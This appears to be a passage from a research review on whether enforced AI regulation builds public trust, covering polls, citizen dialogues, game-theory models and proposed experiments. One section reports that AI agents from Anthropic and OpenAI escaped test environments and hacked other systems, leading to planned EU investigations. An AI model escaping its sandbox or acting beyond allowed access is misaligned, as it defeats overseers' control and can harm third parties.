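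Field Reid and colleagues also clarify the word "expect", which is ambiguous in much of this literature. When they write that the public "expect" something of AI regulation, they mean that people think it should happen, not that they predict it will. Trust depends on the prediction, so participants who are reported to "expect regulators to hold companies to account" may have no confidence that regulators will.

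### Dialogues and panels in 2025 and 2026

More recent dialogues have asked about regulators' powers, mostly in healthcare. In March and April 2026, the Health Foundation, a British charity, and Ipsos held three workshops with members of the public in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff. The MHRA reports 75 participants and Ipsos reports 78. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities for AI* reports that participants ranked accuracy as their highest priority and wanted regulators to be able to step in if problems emerged after a product was in use. *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes support for AI in healthcare as conditional on strong safeguards.

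These participants favoured strict requirements for uses such as diagnosis and accepted lighter ones for administrative tasks, as long as some oversight remained. This is evidence that people who demand enforcement don't always want more rules. Members of the government commission that would recommend the new rules helped design the research and could observe the workshops, which may have made regulation seem the natural answer. But a regulator looking only for support would probably not have wanted to hear that some products need less scrutiny.

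The charity coalition National Voices held three online workshops that March with people such exercises often miss: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. According to the MHRA's summary, participants wanted rigorous checks before use, monitoring afterwards and clear ways to halt a system that was causing harm. They thought having someone accountable for harm was more important than having the technology explained to them.

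Outside the UK, the most relevant exercise is Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, from October 2025. In it, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals in Colorado's AI law, including the legal responsibilities of developers and of businesses that use their systems. The law covers systems that make decisions in areas such as jobs and housing, not chatbots or catastrophic risks. The final report is the best starting point for finding opinions on legal duties before and after discussion.

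Unlike most dialogues, the poll also had control groups, with 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. In a hypothetical example, support for compulsory audits rises from 60% to 72% among people who take part in a discussion, and from 60% to 65% in a control group over the same period, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. The discussion then accounts for about 7 of the 12 points. With groups the size of the national ones, the difference between the final figures would have a margin of error of more than 8 points, so those 7 points could be due to chance. With groups the size of Colorado's, the margin would be about 17 points.

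A workshop on AI regulation in Taiwan in December 2024 also measured opinion on five statements before and after discussion. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes its "polarisation index", which divides the spread of opinion afterwards by the spread beforehand. A figure below 1 means people moved closer together. The index doesn't measure which way they moved, so a group that converged on voluntary codes could get the same score as one that converged on fines.

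A recent European citizens' panel of about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy after a three-month process, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. AI was one of many topics. None of the four headings that group the recommendations concerns the enforcement of AI rules, so the panel is not evidence of what Europeans think about safety commitments.

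### Reasons to test

Participants in these discussions gave several reasons for wanting enforcement. The reasons people give in conversation may not be what affects their trust, as the requests for detail in the Thinks study suggest, but each reason implies a prediction that an experiment could test.

Distrust of the profit motive came up most widely. If that is what bothers people, they should trust a promise more when someone with no stake in the result checks it, even if the company would pay no fine for breaking it. An experiment could describe the same safety test to everyone and separately vary who runs it and whether there is a penalty for breaking the promise. The White House accord of September 2026 is an intermediate case because the company hires the external auditor. People who distrust the company might not trust an auditor it pays.

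Others wanted somewhere to take a complaint. A man in the Thinks study objected that there was "no route to question if you need to challenge something", and a woman asked who would be accountable when AI went wrong. Field Reid and colleagues likewise found that people want to be able to appeal against decisions made by AI. A fine paid to the state does not help someone who has lost a benefit or received the wrong diagnosis, so a right to appeal or to compensation might build more trust than a larger penalty. This may not apply to the most serious AI risks, because a complaints office would do little to reassure someone worried about an engineered pandemic.

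The power to stop a product, which the healthcare groups wanted, fits those risks better. If people care more about stopping harm than punishing it, they should trust a regulator that can withdraw a model more than one that can only impose a fine. The EU's AI Act should then reassure people more than California's SB 53, whose main sanction is a fine. To test this, researchers would have to describe both laws to the same people, since Europeans and Californians differ in many other ways.

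Doubts about whether the law can keep up may limit all of these effects. People who think a regulator will always be years behind the industry have little reason to be impressed by its powers. An experiment that adds a large fine to a promise might therefore find no average effect, even if the fine matters a lot to people who believe someone would notice a breach. Researchers should ask participants how likely they think it is that someone would notice, as well as whether they trust the promise.

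## Testing whether visible enforcement creates trust

Many people say that laws would make them more comfortable with AI, and people who think existing rules are adequate tend to trust AI more. Neither finding shows that seeing a rule enforced makes people more trusting. An experiment could test this, but as of early December 2026, no published experiment was known to have varied whether an AI rule carried inspections or penalties. Game-theory models help explain how visible enforcement could create trust or fail to.

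### What people say would reassure them

The most quoted figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), a UK survey run with the Alan Turing Institute. In late 2024, the institutes asked 3,513 people what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them pick several answers. The most common answer was laws and regulations (72%), followed by procedures for appealing against AI decisions (65%) and information about how a system had reached a decision (61%).

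The sample is better than most in this field. It came from a panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) recruited at random. Of those invited, 62% took part, and interviewers telephoned 222 people who were offline or preferred to talk. NatCen adds that the wish for laws was widely shared across the political spectrum.

But respondents who say a law "would make me more comfortable" are predicting their own reaction. To measure the law's effect, a researcher needs to compare how comfortable people are under the law with how comfortable similar people are without it. These respondents also had to imagine the law, since the UK had no comprehensive AI legislation, and most of them presumably imagined one that worked.

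People can sincerely predict that a law would make them more comfortable with AI and still be wrong. Suppose 72% say a law would help, but after Parliament passes one, the share who are comfortable with AI rises only from 40% to 42%. This could happen because many of them never heard about the law, or found it weaker than the one they had in mind. Some people probably also tick "laws and regulations" just to say that there should be some.

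Another survey gives reason to doubt that people can predict their own trust precisely. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 48,340 people in 47 countries said whether they would be more willing to trust an AI system if various safeguards were in place. Laws, regulations or policies scored 84%, as did training staff in responsible use and monitoring the system's accuracy. If people were comparing the effects on their trust, it would be odd for a law and a training course to score the same. It seems more likely that they were agreeing that safeguards are good. The first item also includes "policies", which could mean a company's own, so it doesn't separate enforced commitments from voluntary ones.

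Checks by an independent third party came last, at 74%, although independence was one of the things people in the British dialogues cared about most.

The British figure rose from 62% in 2022–23 to 72%, which the institute presents as growing demand for regulation. It warns that comparisons between the two surveys are only indicative, because they used different samples and the earlier one left out Northern Ireland. Even if the rise is real, it doesn't necessarily mean that people gained faith in the law. Concern about AI grew over the same period, so people had more unease for a law to relieve. For example, the share worried about its use in assessing welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%.

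In the survey's other much-quoted result, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just companies, to have the power to stop a product that risks serious harm. This doesn't show whether people expect that power to be used well, or whether they would rely on a product because somebody could withdraw it. When asked who should be most responsible for safe use, the same respondents were as likely to name AI companies as an independent regulator (58% each). Many evidently want companies to be responsible for safe use and the government or a regulator to be able to stop them.

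In December 2025 the institute published a further poll, of 1,928 UK adults. CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* reports that 89% supported an independent regulator with enforcement powers. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), a more detailed account written for the institute, reports that 89% thought it important that AI is regulated independently and 89% supported a power to halt the use of harmful tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 78% (89 plus 89, minus 100) held both views. The magazine's summary is a reasonable description of what most people want, but the share who want both could be 11 points lower than it reports.

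When the poll came out, Michael Birtwistle, one of the institute's directors, told CIR Magazine that "trust is built with meaningful incentives to manage harm," citing food, aviation and medicines. He may be right, but the poll can't show this, because respondents described the regulation they would like and had no existing regulator to react to. In the same poll, 84% were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. So at least 73% wanted independent regulation but worried about how the government would regulate. A new regulator would have to earn these people's trust, and the power to fine might not be enough.

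### Belief in the rules goes with trust in AI

A survey can also measure trust and beliefs about regulation separately and check whether they are related. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, belief that current rules are adequate had a correlation of 0.67 with trust in AI, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in one answer therefore account statistically for about 45% of the variation in the other (0.67 squared), which is very high for an opinion survey.

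The researchers then used a statistical model to compare four possible influences on trust. The institutional factor, as they call it, had the largest coefficient, 0.62, against 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. The University of Melbourne and KPMG describe this factor as the strongest "driver" of trust. It combines belief in safeguards with confidence in governments, technology companies, universities and others to use AI in the public interest. Someone who thinks well of Google and has never heard of an AI law could score quite high on it, so the coefficient does not isolate the effect of enforcement.

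The word "adequate" is also ambiguous, since people may consider rules adequate because the rules are strong or because they think AI needs few. The country results offer some support for the second reading. In India, over 70% thought current safeguards were sufficient, but a majority thought there was already too much AI regulation, and only 48% thought regulation was needed at all. In Germany, which comes under the EU's AI Act, a third or less considered the rules adequate, though most of the Act's duties had yet to apply. The pattern was similar for income. High earners were much more likely than low earners to find the rules sufficient (69% to 28%) and about twice as likely to trust AI. They were also the least likely to want regulation, so strong enforcement is unlikely to explain their trust.

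So trust could easily cause belief in the rules. A person who uses a chatbot every day without trouble might come to think well of it and infer that whoever is in charge must be doing a decent job. Few people can have gone from knowing the rules to trusting the product, because 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or government policy on AI in their country. In the Czech Republic, another country under the AI Act, 5% were aware of any.

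A third factor, such as general optimism about technology, could also produce both answers. If that optimism correlated at 0.82 with each of them, and nothing else connected them, they would still correlate with each other at 0.82 × 0.82, or 0.67. The wording probably adds to the overlap. One of the four statements measuring adequacy was that there are enough safeguards "to make me feel comfortable" with AI, and feeling comfortable with AI is very close to trusting it.

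British data raise the same difficulty. The Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* quotes Helen Margetts, a professor there, as saying that enthusiasm for AI in a 2025 poll of 3,727 adults was strongly related to trust in public institutions to regulate it. But regular users of AI were also more trusting and optimistic about it, and they were more often young, male and well paid.

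Researchers have to choose whether to treat trust as the predictor or the outcome, and they don't all choose the same way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), based on a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, treats trust in institutions and in AI as a predictor of support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it. The global study looks at a different outcome, but in general, when one survey measures everything at once, researchers can seldom tell from the numbers alone what came first.

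Changes over time provide a little more evidence. The University of Queensland's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a report on the previous wave of the global study, found that trust in AI had risen since 2020 in Australia, the UK, the US, Canada and Germany, while views on the adequacy of the rules had not changed. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI across 17 countries fell from 52% to 43%, and the average rating of the rules again did not change.

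This means that something other than belief in the rules was affecting trust in those years, perhaps people's experience of chatbots. Better rules might still affect trust, since opinion of the rules hardly changed and so had little chance to influence it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) also reports that each wave used a new sample. To find out whether people who gain confidence in the rules later gain trust in AI, researchers would have to interview the same people more than once.

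### What experiments have and haven't varied

In the global study, Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to answer about generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring or AI in general. They could also have told a random subset of respondents that an inspector checks the system and told the others nothing. The difference in trust between those groups would have been better evidence of whether visible enforcement creates trust than the correlation of 0.67.

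Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment on AI rules is the closest published work to a test of whether visible enforcement creates trust. They told respondents that some proposals involved "public regulation by government authorities" and others "private self-regulation by technology firms". Some respondents probably took the first phrase to imply inspections and fines, but the proposals mentioned neither, and the experiment measured preferences, not trust.

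A direct test could start with the invented poll about a promise of outside laboratory tests and add randomly assigned groups who read that a law requires the tests or that inspectors check them. To study *visible* enforcement, the researchers would also need to compare people who read that a regulator can fine companies with people who read that it fined one last year. The study would need about 1,570 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in trust between two groups.

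Even a clear effect in an experiment would be smaller among the general public, because participants read the text they are given, while most people don't read about regulators. In the global study, 17% of people knew of an AI law or policy. If the same share heard about enforcement and it raised their trust by 10 points, average trust would rise by 1.7 points. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people could not reliably detect a change that small.

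Researchers have run experiments of this kind on other regulators. *Regulators as guardians of trust?*, by Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Femke de Vries and Robin Bouwman, examines whether a regulator that discloses information about its work raises trust in the sector it oversees. The subtitle reports a "contingent and modest positive effect". An earlier experiment by Grimmelikhuijsen and other colleagues, in the Netherlands and South Korea, found that transparency had a subdued and sometimes negative effect on trust in government. That study concerned government in general, not inspections or fines, so it bears only loosely on AI enforcement. Still, these results are probably a reason to doubt that publishing more will produce a lot more trust.

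The consultancy PA Consulting has reported that 82% of people felt more protected when they had heard of the regulator. This fits the idea that visibility matters. But people who know a regulator's name may be better informed or more trusting to begin with, and feeling "more protected" is again self-reported, with no measurement of the effect itself. Having heard of a regulator is also much weaker exposure to enforcement than seeing it act.

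### Where visibility enters

A simple model shows what visible enforcement would have to do. A user gains b from relying on a safe AI system and loses L from relying on an unsafe one. If q is the chance that the developer has complied with the safety rules, and compliance makes the system safe, relying on it pays when

q × b > (1 − q) × L, which rearranges to q > L ÷ (b + L).

With b = 1 and L = 4, the user should rely on the system only if the chance of compliance is above 0.8. This threshold rises with the possible loss, to 0.9 at L = 9 and 0.99 at L = 99.

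The developer, as before, weighs the cost of safety against the chance of detection times the penalty. Leaving reputation aside, that calculation doesn't depend on what the public sees. The developer needs to know that inspectors are likely to catch a violation, and it can learn that from the inspectors. The user's calculation depends on q, which the user can't observe, so visibility matters to the user.

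Suppose that 60% of developers would comply anyway and the rest comply only if the regulator is active enough to deter them. With an active regulator, q is 1. With a passive one that catches 10% of breaches, q is 0.6. A user who can't tell which kind of regulator is in charge, and thinks the chance of an active one is w, should estimate q at 0.6 + 0.4w. That exceeds 0.8 only when w is above one half. In other words, this user needs to think it more likely than not that somebody is really inspecting. The results, in units of b, are:

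| | User thinks the regulator is active | User thinks it is passive |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator is active | Relies on the system and gains 1 | Stays away and misses a gain of 1 |
| Regulator is passive | Relies on the system and loses 1 on average | Stays away and loses nothing |

The average loss of 1 in the bottom row comes from 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4. A government that publicises a law and then doesn't pay for inspectors should worry about that box, because trust goes up and users are worse off than if they had never heard of the law. The top right box shows the opposite problem, where enforcement works but nobody outside the industry knows.

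A published fine has a less predictable effect than a published inspection. It is good evidence that the regulator is active, so it raises w. But it also shows that at least one developer broke the rules in spite of the regulator, so users may lower their estimate of how well deterrence works. If they now think that 85% of developers comply under an active regulator, they can still be persuaded to rely on the system, because 0.85 is above 0.8. If their estimate falls to 75%, even certainty that the regulator is active will not persuade them. The same fine could therefore reassure people about a chatbot and put them off a system that might do serious damage. The effect also depends on what people believed before, since someone who already assumed that companies cheat learns mainly that they sometimes get caught.

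Clean inspection reports avoid this difficulty, but after many of them a sceptical reader may wonder whether the inspections are thorough.

### What the published models add

This simple version doesn't explain why the regulator is active or passive. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) gives the regulator motives too. Its model has three populations: users who trust an AI system or don't, developers who comply with the rules or don't, and regulators who enforce the rules or save the cost of enforcement. Members of each population tend to copy their most successful peers. This branch of mathematics, evolutionary game theory, doesn't require anyone to be fully rational or well informed.

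The user's condition for trusting is the same as above. Alalawi and colleagues write the payoff from an unsafe system as ε times the payoff from a safe one, so a user gains on average by trusting when the share of compliant developers exceeds ε ÷ (ε − 1). If a user gains 1 from a safe system and loses 4 from an unsafe one, ε is −4 and the threshold is again 0.8.

In the basic version, regulators always do better by not enforcing, because enforcement costs money and brings them nothing. Developers notice that nobody is checking and cut corners. If unsafe AI does users real harm, the system settles into a state where regulators don't enforce, developers don't build safely and users don't trust AI. Raising the penalties doesn't change this, because no one imposes them.

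Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. One is to reward regulators for each unsafe developer they catch. This helps, but compliance can still rise and fall in cycles. In their model, when all users trust, catching an unsafe developer is worth 1.5 to a regulator after the costs of punishment, and running an enforcement system costs 0.5. Enforcing is therefore worthwhile only while more than a third of developers are unsafe. When the share falls below that, regulators stop enforcing and developers start cutting corners again.

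In the other remedy, users can see each regulator's reputation, and they refuse to use AI overseen by a regulator with a bad one. Regulators in the model receive funding worth 4 only when people adopt the technology, so a regulator that stops enforcing loses its income. If enforcement costs 0.5, a regulator gains from it even when every developer is already complying, provided that more than one user in eight (0.5 ÷ 4) is willing to trust. The simulations then reach a state with enforcement, safe products and trust. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding is worth, the remedy fails. It even leaves users worse off if unsafe AI would have been of some benefit to them, because those who wait for a good regulator give up a useful product.

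This is the best theoretical argument for visible enforcement. In it, enforcement gives the public a reason to trust, as people usually argue, but the public's readiness to withdraw its trust also gives the regulator a reason to enforce. A public that trusted everyone unconditionally would therefore get worse regulation.

The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that reputations are public, accurate and free to look up, but most people in the global study couldn't name an AI law. The second is that the regulator's income depends on people using AI. That is plausible for a private auditing firm, which Alalawi and colleagues partly have in mind, but a tax-funded public authority keeps its budget when users stay away. Political embarrassment might motivate a public authority in the same way as lost income, though presumably less reliably.

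A defender of voluntary commitments could make the same argument without a regulator. In the model, a developer gains 4 from selling a product and spends 0.5 on safety. If users could see the developer's own safety record and would leave a company that cut corners, the developer would do better to comply whenever the chance of discovery was above one in eight, even without a fine. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument is weak in assuming that users would discover cut corners, as the attempt to score the White House commitments showed. Switching to a competitor also doesn't protect users from someone else's misuse of a model.

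Later models loosen some of these assumptions, and their results are less tidy. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) no longer assumes that information is free, and adds commentators who can either pay to investigate developers and regulators properly or skip the effort. This seems an improvement, since a regulator's reputation comes from people who have costs and motives of their own.

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play users, developers and regulators. Incentives promoted effective regulation when users trusted fully, while conditional trust could damage cooperation, which is nearly the reverse of what Alalawi and colleagues found. The level at which trust emerged could also depend on which language model was playing. These results suggest that the benefit of conditional trust depends on how the players behave, and nobody has yet measured how people behave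 in this situation. They don't refute the earlier finding, because language models are no better a guide to the British or American public than Alalawi and colleagues' equations are.

*Trust or Check?* (2026) models trust as checking on a developer less often over repeated interactions, whereas earlier models treat it as a single decision to adopt a product. If users stop checking altogether, companies can shift more and more risk onto them. Visible enforcement could therefore backfire in principle, by persuading people that they no longer need to pay attention. In a survey, the resulting rise in trust would look like an improvement.

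In all of the models, trust depends on incentives, but the models differ on whether wary users help. None of them includes data from people. They are mainly useful for showing that an empirical study should measure whether the public can tell an active regulator from a passive one, and what people do differently when they can.

### The EU as a live test

Researchers can now study trust in a real regulator in Europe, which is better than asking about a hypothetical one. The European Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

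The law gained force in August without anything happening that most people would notice, so little change in trust that month would be consistent with any theory. A formal investigation of two famous companies in December would be visible, which would make it a much fairer test of the claim that seeing enforcement creates trust. But the news would also remind people of the hacking. Trust in the companies could fall while confidence in the Commission rose, and a question about trust in "AI" would mix the two together. The investigations might also fail, because some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers this sort of testing. If they are right, the public will see a regulator without the power it seemed to have.

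By early December, no survey had emerged that could show whether visible enforcement affects trust. The Melbourne and KPMG study could provide a baseline for one. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 22 EU countries, as well as in the UK, Switzerland and Norway, between November 2024 and January 2025, long before the Commission could fine anyone. If the study is repeated in 2027, the change in trust inside the EU could be compared with the change outside it.

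A comparison between two countries would be crude. With 1,000 people per country in each wave, the change in Germany minus the change in Britain has a margin of error of about 6 points, even for simple random samples. Pooling all 22 EU countries and all three non-EU countries reduces the calculated margin to just under 3 points. The real uncertainty is larger, because three countries are very few and a scandal in any of them would distort the result. Norway is also a doubtful comparison, since it adopts much of the EU's market law. The British use the same chatbots as the Germans and read about the same investigations, so EU enforcement may affect trust in Britain too, and the comparison would then understate its effect.

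A quicker design would need no second country. A polling company could interview a random sample of Europeans every day for some weeks before and after the Commission's announcement, and compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Little else would have time to change in those few days. Interviewers should ask separately about trust in the company's promises, in the Commission and in the products. They should also ask whether the respondent has heard of the investigation, because if hardly anyone has, finding no change in trust would show only that the enforcement wasn't visible. The interviews have to start before the Commission acts, which leaves very little time, according to Bloomberg's account.

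## Testing whether trust in existing regulators carries over to AI

Few countries have an AI regulator with a record to judge, but most have medicines agencies, financial watchdogs and food inspectors, some of them decades old. A government might therefore try to win trust in AI rules by giving the work to one of these bodies or by setting up a similar one. People seem to draw on regulators they know when they think about what an AI regulator should do, and those with a better general opinion of a government also tend to trust it more on AI. But no survey found by early December 2026 measured whether trust in a particular regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), extends to its work on AI.

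### Borrowing a model and extending trust

*Transfer of trust* means that trust in an existing institution raises trust in its handling of AI, or in a new AI regulator. It is easy to confuse with using an existing institution as a model for regulating AI. Someone who says AI needs "something like the drug regulator" may only mean that somebody should check products before companies sell them, and may think the drug regulator itself is slow or too close to the industry. Some British focus-group participants used financial and school inspectors as examples when reasoning about AI. They evidently found the model useful, but that doesn't show how much they trusted the inspectors.

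An experiment could test whether comparing an AI regulator to the FDA raises trust because people trust the FDA or because the form of regulation is familiar. Researchers would ask people how much they trust the FDA, preferably some weeks before the experiment so that the question doesn't influence later answers. Everyone would then read about a new agency that must approve advanced AI models before release, and a random half would also read that it would work as the FDA does with drugs. Trust in the FDA would be carrying over if the comparison raised trust in the new agency only among people who trust the FDA. If the increase were the same whatever people thought of the FDA, familiarity would explain it.

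Transfer can also reduce trust in a new regulator. Suppose the comparison raises trust by 10 points among people who trust the FDA and lowers it by 5 points among everyone else. If 60% trust the FDA, the average gain is 4 points (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5). If 40% do, the average gain is 1 point. A researcher who looked only at that average would probably conclude that the comparison made no difference. With 2,000 people divided equally among the four groups, the margin of error on the 15-point difference between the two effects would be about ±9 points, so the study is feasible.

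### Polls about an agency like the FDA

The best-known poll on the drug-regulator model is now mostly of historical interest. In January 2023, Monmouth University Poll (2023) asked 805 American adults whether they favoured a federal agency to regulate AI "similar to how the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices". Overall, 55% were in favour and 41% were opposed. Support was 70% among Democrats, 56% among independents and 36% among Republicans.

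Two other polls that year asked about an agency without mentioning the FDA. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found in July that 56% of voters supported a federal agency and 14% did not. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *VPA AI Polling Report* (2023) found in September that 62% of adults supported one and 38% opposed it. These results don't suggest that mentioning the FDA made an agency more popular. The comparison may have lowered support, but the difference is too small to tell. Without Monmouth's "don't know" answers, its figure rises to 57%, and the remaining 5-point gap with Vanderbilt is within the margin of error.

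The gap among Republicans is harder to attribute to chance, since 54% of them supported the agency in the Vanderbilt poll and 36% in Monmouth's. Mentioning the FDA may have reduced their support. But opinions could also have changed in the eight months between the polls, when many people first used a chatbot.

Republicans were no longer the exception by June 2026, when the AI Policy Institute found 68% support for drug-style review and 20% for light-touch oversight. Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 64% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats supported formal review before release. In July, Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reported strong backing in political battlegrounds for a new federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test. People who give these answers favor checks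 before release, but they could do so without trusting any existing regulator.

### Trust in governments and the EU to regulate AI

Pew Research Center has the broadest evidence about actual institutions. In early 2025 it surveyed 3,605 adults in the United States and, according to IT-Online, 28,333 in 24 other countries. The table gives the median of the 25 countries' results. The first row comes from *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), and the others come from *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2025).

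| Whom people judged | Trust it to regulate AI effectively | Do not |
|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 32% |
| The European Union | 53% | 34% |
| The United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece, where about four in ten people trusted the EU. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as they trusted the United States (44%).

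These surveys also come closest to providing published evidence that trust carries over to AI. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. If between half and three-quarters of Poles viewed the EU favourably, the correlation between the two answers would be about 0.4. In Turkey, 57% of people who viewed the United States favourably trusted it on AI, compared with 12% of those who did not.

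So people who like an institution tend to trust it more on AI. But people may like the EU because they share its politics, not because they think it regulates well. In Germany, 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of everyone else. In Australia, 53% of people on the right trusted the United States, compared with 15% on the left, though both groups presumably knew about equally little of what American AI regulators had done.

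Enthusiasm for AI may also raise trust in anyone who might regulate it, since people who expect AI to turn out well have less reason to worry about who is in charge. Of Greeks who were mainly excited about AI, 62% trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those who were mainly concerned. In Mexico, 56% of the excited group trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 32% of the concerned group.

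The wording also matters, because Pew Research Center asked about countries rather than governments. In March 2025, 47% of Americans had little or no trust in "the U.S." to regulate AI effectively. When Pew asked instead about confidence in the US government, 62% had little or none in 2024 and 67% in February 2026, according to its *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Some people probably think better of their country than of its government, since opinion is unlikely to have improved by 15 points and then worsened by 20. The international figures may therefore overstate trust in regulators.

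### What happened when the government changed

The two surveys about the US government are useful in another way, because a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one between them. The table shows the shares with little or no confidence:

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
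| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. By 2026 they were 13 points less likely, a swing of 29 points. The parties were about equally worried about AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use.

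This is better evidence of transfer than the comparison of Poles because it shows that trust in an institution on AI changed when its leadership changed. But the new administration also revoked federal AI safety requirements, so Democrats may have been judging its policy as well as its party. Republicans, however, became more confident under the same policy, which looks more like party loyalty than an assessment of the rules. The parties also moved apart by 13 points on AI companies, perhaps because people associated the companies with the new president, so some of the 29-point shift may not be about government.

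This swing is a risk to consider when designing an AI regulator. If the public sees the agency as part of the administration, about half the country may stop trusting it after an election, even if its inspectors work the same way as before.

### Named regulators

Medicine is the most promising field for studying trust in a named regulator, because the FDA already approves some AI tools as medical devices. Omnicuris describes a study in which 67% of American adults called FDA approval fairly or very important for an AI tool that screens for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. They may trust the FDA, or they may simply worry about any medical product that has not gone through the usual process.

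Healthcare Purchasing News' *Survey Finds Patients More Likely to Trust Medical AI* (2026) describes another study, which looked at what affects people's choices about AI-assisted medical visits. FDA approval and certification by health authorities significantly increased public confidence. Accuracy mattered most, and having a clinician present made people 18.4% more likely to choose the visit. The study comes closer to showing that a regulator's approval has an effect, but the FDA was doing its ordinary job of judging a medical product. The result doesn't show that people would trust the FDA, or an agency modelled on it, to judge the dangers of a general-purpose AI model.

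Carpenter, Feldman and colleagues also surveyed 2,021 Americans to find out why people mistrust the FDA (*Trust in the Food and Drug Administration*, 2024). Cardiovascular Business' *Public trust in US health agencies falls under Trump* reported on a February 2026 survey of more than 1,600 adults, who had more confidence in the American Heart Association, a charity, than in the FDA. If trust does carry over to AI, an AI agency that took the FDA's name in 2026 would have inherited its declining reputation.

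Trust in a regulator may not extend beyond its expertise. In 2024, 66% of people in the UK said government regulators did not understand emerging technologies well enough, the highest share in 28 countries, according to UKTN's *Majority of Brits don’t trust the government to regulate AI* (2024). Someone could hold that view and still trust the medicines regulator's chemists.

A British pollster could measure the correlation by asking people how much they trust the MHRA (medicines), the Financial Conduct Authority, Ofcom (communications) and the Information Commissioner's Office (data protection), first in general and later on AI. The pollster should also ask about an institution with no role in AI, such as the fire service, because some people are more trusting than others. If trust in Ofcom on AI correlated at 0.5 with general trust in Ofcom and at 0.4 with trust in the fire service, most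 of the apparent transfer would come from that difference between people.

### Why people want rules from governments they distrust

Americans' support for AI rules does not seem to come mainly from trust in government. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, the Los Angeles Times reports. In the same poll, 67% disapproved of the president's handling of AI, so at least about 47% (80 plus 67, minus 100) held both views. Confidence in the opposition party was also limited. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither was.

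Similarly, in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 57% of voters said the administration did not take AI's risks seriously enough, and majorities in both parties wanted stricter rules. The pattern dates back to at least 2023, when 76% of voters wanted the federal government to regulate AI but only 39% thought it was up to the job, according to Fox News. At least 37% therefore wanted regulation without believing the government could manage it. In a 2026 poll, 63% lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share Fox News describes as largely unchanged since 2023.

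Some people who distrust the government on AI still want stricter rules because they think the administration takes AI too lightly. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed for its report on the poll, complained that under the president "we're not going to regulate them", meaning the companies. She didn't expect the Democrats to do better. She objected to inaction, which a law would address. Many Americans seem to agree. In early 2026, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI. In May, two-thirds thought that government policy would probably or certainly not ensure appropriate use of AI, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. That may also reflect an expectation that the government won't try.

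One common explanation for why people would want rules from a government they consider incapable is that they distrust companies even more. In July 2023, 82% of voters didn't trust technology executives to regulate AI, Axios reported. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety", according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

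But in February 2026, Pew Research Center found more doubt about the government than about companies. It asked about different tasks, though, with 67% doubting that the government would regulate effectively and 59% doubting that companies would behave responsibly. When Verasight asked who should have the final say in a safety dispute, far more people chose the government than the companies. People probably don't distrust companies more in every respect, but they seem to trust them less than the government with that decision.

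Voters who distrust both the government and companies can still reasonably prefer government regulation. A voter who gives the government a 35% chance of policing AI well and companies a 20% chance should choose the government. A poor regulator can also be worth having as a second check. If a company catches half of its dangerous faults and a regulator catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 70%.

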